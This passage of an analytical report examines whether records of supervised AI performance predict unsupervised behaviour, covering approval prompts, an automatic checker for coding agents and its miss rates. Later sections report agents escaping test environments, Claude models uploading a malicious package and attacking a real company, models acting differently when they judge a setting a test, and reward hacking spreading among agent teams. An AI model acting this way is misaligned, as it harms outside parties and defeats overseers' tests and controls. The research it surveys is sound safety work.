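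The result leaves out cancers that all three readers missed, which researchers would find only by following the women for longer. Radiologists also decided which of the AI's warnings to act on, so a clinic without radiologists would need another way to handle the AI's false alarms. The study can't replace the first trial, because a radiologist working with an AI may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one.

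Utah could run a similar test cheaply. For a sample of requests, the doctor would decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, ideally with the patient's full medical record. This would show whether doctors agree with the AI because they reached the same conclusion on their own or because they saw its answer first.

### Faults that pilots handle

Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a typical flight and accidents are very rare, but that record includes flights on which pilots dealt with faults. Holbrook and colleagues (2019), in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, tried to estimate the number of such flights. They cite 388 accidents in about 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016. An earlier study by a US government and industry group had found that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. At that rate, pilots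 would have managed malfunctions on nearly 49 million flights over the decade.

Most of those malfunctions were probably minor. But if even one in 1,000 would have caused an accident without a pilot, there would have been about 49,000 more accidents, over 100 times the real number.

Pilots also cause accidents. Holbrook and colleagues use the common estimate that human error causes about 80% of accidents, which would be about 310 over the decade. Automated aircraft that avoided all 310 would be safer overall only if fewer than one in 157,000 flights with malfunctions needed a pilot to prevent an accident. Nobody knows the real share or can work it out from accident statistics.

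A pilot's success can hide a dangerous fault, as happened with a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor made an automatic system push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The crew, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor the system was using and landed safely in Jakarta. Another crew flew the plane the next morning and encountered the same fault, but didn't switch off the motor, and all 189 people aboard died. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the first captain's maintenance report had left out important details, including the use of that switch. A complete report would have given the engineers a much better chance of finding the fault.

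Regulators are considering whether some flights could operate with fewer pilots, including a proposal to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpit designs, airlines could not sufficiently show that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The pilot at the controls might fall asleep or become ill, nobody would be checking their actions, and a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert.

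The long safety record of two-pilot flights can't show whether one pilot would be safe alone, because both pilots were available throughout. A simulator can test this more directly. In *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had airline pilots handle system failures in a realistic simulator with different crew sizes. Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload and rated safety and their own performance lower, but every crew overcame the failures. This suggests that one pilot can often cope, though a simulator session can't show how often a lone pilot would fail over millions of flights.

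### When a supervised record carries over

A supervised record is more useful for predicting what a system will do alone if the system's answer is logged before the human acts, if someone can later check whether it was right, and if the human doesn't change what the system has to deal with next:

| Setting | Is the system's own answer logged? | Can someone check it later? | Does the human change what follows? |
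| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI and radiologists read a scan separately | Yes | Mostly, through biopsies and later diagnoses | No, the scan stays the same |
| Utah renewals with a doctor's review | Yes | Only by following up the patient | Yes, by refusing a renewal or ordering a test |
| Test car with a safety driver | Only until the takeover | Partly, through simulation | Yes, immediately |
| Airliner with two pilots | Only until the pilots intervene | Partly, through flight data and simulation | Yes, immediately |

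Better logging can't fix the last column, because a takeover changes the situations the software has to handle next. Prescription renewals fall between scans and driving in this respect. A doctor can check each renewal separately, but one decision can affect the next. If a doctor orders a blood test in March and finds kidney disease, the patient can tell the AI about it in June. Without the doctor, the patient might not know, and the AI might keep renewing a drug that has become dangerous. A few months of reviewed renewals can't show how often this would happen. Utah limits the risk by requiring patients to see a doctor at regular intervals.

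## What do human approvals show about an AI agent?

An AI agent that uses approval prompts leaves a better log than a test car does. Each prompt lets the user allow or refuse a single action before it runs, and the log can record the exact action the agent proposed. Someone could later judge how many of those actions were safe, as researchers did with the mammograms. Counting how often the user said yes is much easier, but that number is about as hard to interpret as a disengagement rate.

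### What the user sees

The best data come from coding agents, which write and run software. One of the most popular is Anthropic's Claude Code. Until August 2026, it normally needed the user's approval to run a command or change a file, but not to read one.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a failing test. The agent searches the project and reads a few files without asking permission. Then it proposes an edit, asks to run the test, asks to install a missing package, and asks to run the test again. Each time, the programmer can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. A day's work can produce hundreds of these requests.

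*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most commercial agents show the user only the raw command on a single line. The user may not be able to judge the command from that. If it runs a script, for instance, approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. We can't tell from these reports how often users catch bad commands, because a user who refuses one has nothing to report.

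In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the result of too many prompts "approval fatigue". People stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as safety drivers do when the car rarely fails.

### How to read a 97% approval rate

Claude Code's users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Either nearly everything the agent proposes is fine, or people are clicking without reading. These invented cases all have a 97% approval rate over 10,000 prompts:

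| | Dangerous proposals | Share of these refused | Other proposals refused | Dangerous actions that run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe agent, careful user | 10 | 90% | 291 | 1 |
| Safe agent, careless user | 10 | 10% | 299 | 9 |
| Risky agent, careless user | 500 | 10% | 250 | 450 |

The number of refusals limits how many dangerous actions the user can have caught, but the user may have approved many others. If a user refuses only one dangerous action in ten, then with a 3% refusal rate, up to 30% of all proposals could be dangerous. The true share is probably far lower, but the approval rate can't rule out 30%.

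Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic's earlier approval rate was 93%, so refusals have fallen from 7% to 3%. Like a falling disengagement rate, this drop may mean that the agent has improved or that its users have become less careful.

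Anthropic leans towards inattention as the reason users reject so few commands, partly because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that users are willing to say no. But a very careful user would also reject far more plans than commands, because a plan is partly a matter of taste and most commands in a coding task are routine.

The 97% also leaves out any action users have told the program not to ask about. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

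### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not what behaviour the study was about. Once in each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose.

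Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. It reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

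The checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the checker allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just six more than the checker alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for the checker to judge seem to have been hard for people too.

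Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in agents that run for hours without stopping to ask. It published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% the checker missed and wants more independent confirmation. Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

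### What changes when the reviewer leaves

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous commands like the ones in the study:

| Who reviews them | Stopped | Run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person early in a session | 170 | 830 |
| The average tester | 136 | 864 |
| A person after 50 prompts | 50 | 950 |
| The automatic checker | 890 | 110 |
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 |

Removing the average tester raises the number that run from 864 to 1,000, or by about 16%. Removing someone who has already answered 50 prompts raises it by about 5%. Replacing the average tester with the checker cuts it from 864 to 110, or by about 87%.

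A reviewer this weak distorts the record far less than a safety driver who catches 99% of failures, but only because the reviewer lets most of the harm happen. Removing the safety driver would multiply the harm by 100.

This applies to a record of harm, which is different from a record of approvals. A company whose users approve everything has in effect been running its agent unsupervised, and could learn a lot by counting what went wrong. But that count is hard to complete, because although people notice a deleted database, a leaked password may come to light months later or never.

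The checker also differs from a safety driver in that it can stay in place, so a record of the agent and the checker working together remains relevant as long as the company keeps both.

### Would people catch a real danger?

All of these calculations depend on the 13.6% figure. With 1,053 testers, its sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but the catch rate for real dangers could be very different.

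The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than someone working on their company's live database. They also knew less about the projects. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. The user might know at once which branches matter, while a tester unfamiliar with the project would not. However, this deletion looks like part of the job, which could make it easier to approve than a command unrelated to the task.

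Most users may encounter far fewer than one dangerous command per session, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. If so, the share of dangerous commands caught in everyday use could be lower than 13.6%.

Some dangers also can't be seen in any single approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, a few steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless they remember how the agent made the file.

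Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval prompt's design matters by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24% with one that repeated the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain how much summarizing the facts helped compared with listing them in a plain log.

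People took a median of 33 seconds to answer the fuller prompt, compared with 16 for the conventional one. At that rate, answering 100 prompts a day would take nearly an hour, and many users would presumably switch the fuller prompt off. People also refused 14% of the safe requests with the fuller prompt, compared with 8% with the conventional one.

Outside software, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 60% of these.

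The last column here shows how much harm would rise if the reviewer left, calculated as 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate):

| Study and prompt | How common unsafe requests were | Share refused | Harm without the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, coding agent | One per session | 14% | 1.2 times as much |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45% | 1.8 times |
| Yan, every action approved individually | 7 in 18 | 60% | 2.5 times |
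| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | Half | 76% | 4.1 times |

People did better where unsafe requests were common, as research on vigilance would predict. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and kinds of harm, so we can't attribute the whole difference to frequency.

How often reviewers stop a harmful action depends on the kind of harm. In Yan's study, 79% of the people who had to approve every action refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The call posed little danger, so approving it may have been more a reasonable choice than a lapse. A reviewer's overall catch rate therefore depends on which actions the researcher counts as harmful.

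Fatigue doesn't explain everything in that study either. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. They mostly chose "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who had to answer every prompt. Asking people less often doesn't guarantee more careful answers, at least in a session this short.

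The lowest figure comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. The result is hard to compare with the others because participants weren't answering approval prompts about a single visible command, but it is a reason not to assume that 13.6% is unusually low.

### The checker's score varies too

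The checker's 89% also applies only to the commands in that study. Anthropic had earlier tested the checker on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in employees' sessions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 8% to 30%. Employees had found all 52 by refusing them or flagging them afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

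In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not include permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who wrote the request would often know whether it does. Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems, and repeated the advice in August for changes to live infrastructure.

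*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the checker on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate, partly because some file edits never reached it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that outside testing put the miss rate as high as 81%, with 37% of actions outside the checker's scope. If reviewers caught 60% of such cases, replacing them with a checker that missed 81% would double the harm. Because these are stress tests and Anthropic keeps changing the checker, the 81% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the results mean the "eighth" in the earlier calculation applies only to dangers like the ones Anthropic planted.

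Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

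The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates. Suppose the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear.

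### More skill or more trust?

People review less as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.

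Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. On that reading, experienced users have learned when to intervene. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions from real users, also found that people aren't passive. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, more often than it stopped to ask them a question. They corrected it after it had finished even more often.

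But interruptions could rise without any gain in skill. Suppose a user corrects the agent in 9 of every 100 turns. While the prompts are on, four of those corrections are refusals and five are interruptions. Once the user turns the prompts off, all nine have to be interruptions, so the interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% even though the user is no more watchful than before. Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the product's default settings may have pushed new users towards approving every step.

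The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Most interruptions are not about danger either. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Someone who is good at steering an agent may still be poor at spotting a harmful command. They would also have to act quickly, because deleting a folder can take less than a second.

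The independent evidence points more towards trust. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. Frequent agent users did no better than the others, but programmers who knew the language well did, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the faults and beginners 17%. When programmers missed a fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The groups were small, and reviewing code isn't the same as approving commands, but people did not seem to get better at catching agents' mistakes by using agents more.

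In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and didn't make up for it with other safeguards. Among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% versus 43%), though this may be because heavy users hear about more problems. All of these results are self-reported.

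Growing trust may be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Checking less is sensible if the agent needs less correction, but fewer corrections don't by themselves show that it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, similarly warns tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

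A company has to measure which of the agent's errors users catch in order to separate skill from trust. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. A company could test the same users with planted proposals in their first 50 sessions and again after several hundred. Users who caught more the second time would have become more skilled, but if they caught fewer while approving more automatically, their trust would have grown faster than their ability to tell when the agent was wrong.

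## How do AI agents perform when no one reviews each step?

Blocking dangerous commands is a small part of what people do when they supervise an AI agent. They also clarify their instructions, correct early mistakes and stop the agent when it isn't making progress. An agent working alone gets none of this help, and its record of tasks completed under supervision doesn't show how much of that help it needed.

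### What people add besides refusals

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a company's reports page load faster. The agent starts rewriting the database code, and the user points out that the database is fine and the images are too big. The agent shrinks the images and finishes in ten minutes. The log contains a successful task with no refusals, but without the user's correction the agent might have spent the night on the wrong problem.

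*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model for research work, includes a study in which the model's developers recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks where they used agents while building it. A person resolved the difficulty in 76% of the tasks, the agent recovered by itself in 23%, and nobody solved the problem in 1%. People mostly helped by supplying missing context or clarifying the request (35% of tasks), or by diagnosing the fault or changing the method (another 35%). They took over the work in only 0.7% of tasks, so a log that counted only takeovers, as California's did, would have left out about 99% of the help.

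The 76% may overstate how much the agents needed people, because someone watching may step in before the agent has time to recover. The figure also relies on the developers' memories.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Sessions that ran into trouble ended in verified success 15% of the time if the user seemed to be an expert in the subject, and 4% of the time if they seemed to be a novice.

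That gap suggests that knowledgeable people are better at rescuing an agent. But an AI model judged each user's expertise from the same transcript, partly by who corrected whom, so users may have been rated more expert because their sessions went well.

### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. If a reviewer fixes nine out of ten errors, one step in 1,000 goes wrong, and the chance rises to 0.999^100, or 90%.

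| Steps in the task | Success alone | Success with the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With this reviewer, the agent can do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

A company usually knows the success rate with the reviewer and wants to know the rate without one. If the reviewer repairs a share c of the errors, then approximately:

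success alone = (success with the reviewer)^(1 ÷ (1 − c))

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with a reviewer would succeed 81% of the time without one if the reviewer had been repairing half its errors, 35% if the reviewer had been repairing nine in ten, and almost never if it was 99 in 100. As with the crash records, the company can't tell from the success rate alone which of these applies.

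These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions are often wrong. A coding agent can run its tests, see that one fails and fix the fault. If it repairs nine in ten of its own errors, it gets through 100 steps 90% of the time without a reviewer.

Self-correction works best when the agent can measure its own progress. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes when it stopped at 5 a.m. His team gives such agents tasks with a numerical score to improve. He still reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, perhaps because a numerical score wouldn't show that a comment was wrong or rude.

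Errors also cluster. Suppose the agent makes no errors on four-fifths of its tasks but misunderstands the rest and gets 5% of their steps wrong. It gets 99% of all steps right but completes about 80% of its 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% expected if each step had an independent 1% chance of error. A reviewer who checks the agent's understanding at the start would then be more useful than one who approves every command.

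An early error can also make later ones more likely or leave the agent stuck. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how far an agent could go before it got help from a person. The agent always succeeded at the simple task of crafting a wooden sword until the limit became quite loose. Its success at crafting a stone pickaxe, a longer task, fell sharply at a much tighter limit because it got into states it couldn't escape by itself.

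### The same work with and without people

Anthropic (2026) compared success rates for two kinds of use in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models. When a customer's software sent Claude a single request and got a single answer, with no person replying in between, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, passing 50% at 3.5 hours. When people chatted with Claude and could correct it as they went, success fell more slowly. Extrapolating from shorter tasks, Anthropic estimated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

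Business customers choose work that suits automation, while chat users choose work that benefits from going back and forth, so human replies may not fully explain why Claude handled tasks five times as long in chat. Both groups probably avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, which makes it look more capable than it would on a random sample of work.

Differences in which tasks people choose for chat and for automation could alone produce a large gap. Suppose Claude succeeds at 80% of easy five-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones, and human replies make no difference. If 70% of the chat tasks are easy and only half of the automated ones are, Claude will succeed at 62% of the chat tasks and 50% of the automated ones. Anthropic also used Claude to judge from the transcripts whether each task had succeeded.

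The index gives good reason not to forecast an agent's performance by multiplying success rates step after step. If Claude succeeded at 60% of one-hour tasks and errors occurred at a steady rate, it would succeed at only 8% of five-hour tasks (0.6^5). The observed rate was about 45%, though some of the difference may come from users avoiding long tasks that they expect to fail.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, compared results on the same tasks. They gave three agents 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where they work. Expert freelancers graded each result, and the agents could then revise failed jobs using the experts' comments:

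| Model | Jobs completed alone | After one round of feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

With feedback, the agents succeeded at about one in five of the jobs they had first failed. They might have succeeded at some of those on a second attempt anyway, and a fairer test would have also given them a retry without feedback. The agents had no web access, the jobs were simple with clear requirements, and all three models are now well out of date. The gain from feedback may now be much larger or smaller.

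Direct human control can help even more. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents in professional software and let a person take over when needed. On one set of tasks, this raised a weaker model's success rate from 6.7% to 66.7%, though the person was doing part of the work. When the agents had to request help, the gains were small because they rarely asked.

*DeskCraft* (2026) found much the same with GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 on desktop tasks. Both did worst when they needed to ask for missing information, and tended to commit to their first guess. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, but the SWE-chat study found the opposite. Like a robotaxi that can't detect when it needs help, an agent that rarely asks is much safer with someone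 watching than with someone on call.

People still often step in on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, like some of the takeovers in Munich. To find out, OpenAI could let a random sample of harmless tasks run without human replies.

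Software can do some of the correcting. *Wink* (2026) describes a live trial in which a system that automatically steered coding agents back on course cut engineers' interventions per session by 4.2%, so engineers still had to step in nearly as often as before.

### Agents that got out

The developers in *Atria Dawn* often turned off approval prompts so that long runs wouldn't stall. The report acknowledges that convenience, rather than a deliberate decision, set the limits on the agents' authority. Over four weeks, the typical number of agent actions per human message rose from 11 to 28.5. Several incidents in 2026 showed how much damage an agent with powerful tools can do when nobody is following its work.

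On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The next day it disclosed that several models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic then searched its own test logs and by September had found four incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems. It published a detailed assessment. In each case the model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours without any human messages.

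In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the setting a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. A research model gained access to an unrelated organisation's system and stopped only when it concluded that the system was real.

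Anthropic thinks these incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as planned, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. But a sealed environment, like a safety driver, can keep harm out of a test record. Suppose an agent tries to attack an outside system in 20 of 1,000 test runs, and the barrier stops it every time. The record contains no harm to outsiders, but if someone removes the barrier, or wrongly believes it is there, the same agent may cause harm 20 times.

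A blocked attempt can leave a full log of what the agent tried to do, unlike a takeover on the road, but finding that log is difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look.

Better containment would not test the agent's behaviour in situations that nobody thought to create. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe, partly because they had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

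The automatic checker that blocked 89% of planted commands in Anthropic's experiment had mixed results when Anthropic later ran it on three of the incidents. It blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. It may have blocked so few of the research model's actions because the attack looked like a normal exercise, which the checker's instructions allowed.

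### When the agent can tell it is a test

The text a language model works from often contains clues about whether the situation is real and whether anyone is watching. The model may act differently as a result, so its behaviour in a test may not carry over even if the tasks are identical. By contrast, a car's driving software generally works the same way whether or not someone is in the driver's seat.

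Anthropic's assessment found evidence that a model may behave worse when it is being tested, whereas people usually worry that it will behave better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in most runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model described the setting as fake in some way in its reasoning. Because the setting was fake, the test can't establish how often these models would do the same to a real company.

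A model's stated beliefs also don't reliably predict what it will do. When researchers edited the original Mythos 5 transcript to make the setting look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Suppose a model causes harm in 1% of the runs it treats as tests and 5% of the runs it treats as real. If it treats 90% of test runs as tests, the measured rate will be 1.4%. If it treats only 10% of runs in real use as tests, the actual rate will be 4.6%, so the test understates the danger. If the model is instead more careless in runs it treats as tests, with the 1% and 5% reversed, the measured rate will be 4.6% and the actual rate 1.4%, so the test overstates the danger.

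Removing the human reviewer may change what the model infers about whether anyone is reading its work. Regular approvals and replies are evidence that someone is, and an agent that has worked for ten hours without a message has less of that evidence. Nobody can measure this effect from sessions in which a person kept replying. Anthropic says that building tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

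### From one agent to a team

Companies increasingly run agents in groups that share files and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a team. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code would fail one test because that test expected a wrong answer. Their instructions were to report an impossible task and not to write code just to satisfy the test.

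When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The record labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents that rarely cheat alone can therefore cheat often in a team. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the tests accept that cheat and every agent reads the record, most of the team may copy it in the next round.

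The team's instructions, as well as its members' behaviour, affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, before agents had anything to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated 44% of the time, while team agents without it cheated 6% of the time. A company that moves an agent into a team will often rewrite the agent's instructions too, so it has to test both changes.

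Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread, but were much less effective once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

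These were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and whenever it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test. Other models changed a great deal:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
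| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A company choosing between the last two models using only the first column would probably pick GPT-4.1, although with 78 agents in each group the gap could be due to chance. After a single accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 was clearly the worse choice.

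## What evidence would justify removing the human?

Vaid learned how agents behave after a teammate cheats by planting an instance of cheating and letting the agents continue without correction. A company that wants to remove a human backup likewise needs evidence from the system acting by itself, and it needs some of that evidence before anyone's safety depends on how the system performs.

### Let the system decide while a person acts

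In silent parallel running, often called shadow mode, the system gets the same information as the person doing the job and records what it would do, but controls nothing. Dembrower and colleagues came close to this with mammograms by logging the AI's answer on each scan separately from the radiologists'. Because the person can't change the system's recorded decisions, nobody has to guess what share of its errors the person caught.

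Shadow mode is also fairly safe for the public. A person drives the whole time, so the crash risk is that of ordinary driving, without the added risk of a human supervisor getting bored because the machine almost never fails.

When the software and the driver disagree, someone still has to work out who was right. Suppose they disagree 2,000 times in 10,000 miles, and 1,990 are matters of taste, such as changing lanes a moment later. The company has to find the other ten. It also has to check some of the cases where they agree, since the driver and the software may have missed the same cyclist.

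A bigger weakness is that the person's driving determines every situation the system encounters. Say the software steers 5 cm too far left each second. With a person driving, the car stays in the middle of its lane and the log records a series of harmless 5 cm errors. Without the person, the car could be half a metre off line after ten seconds, and the log can't show whether the software would have corrected the drift.

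AI agents have the same problem with long tasks. If an agent silently proposes each next step while a programmer works, and matches the programmer 95% of the time, it will match all 20 steps of a task only 36% of the time. In the other 64%, the log shows where the agent would have acted differently but not what would have happened as a result. Shadow mode therefore works much better for separate decisions, like reading scans, than for driving or long projects.

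### Plant failures and count the catches

A company can measure the catch rate by planting failures and counting how many the human stops. Airport security does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Anthropic did it by planting dangerous commands, which only 13.6% of testers refused.

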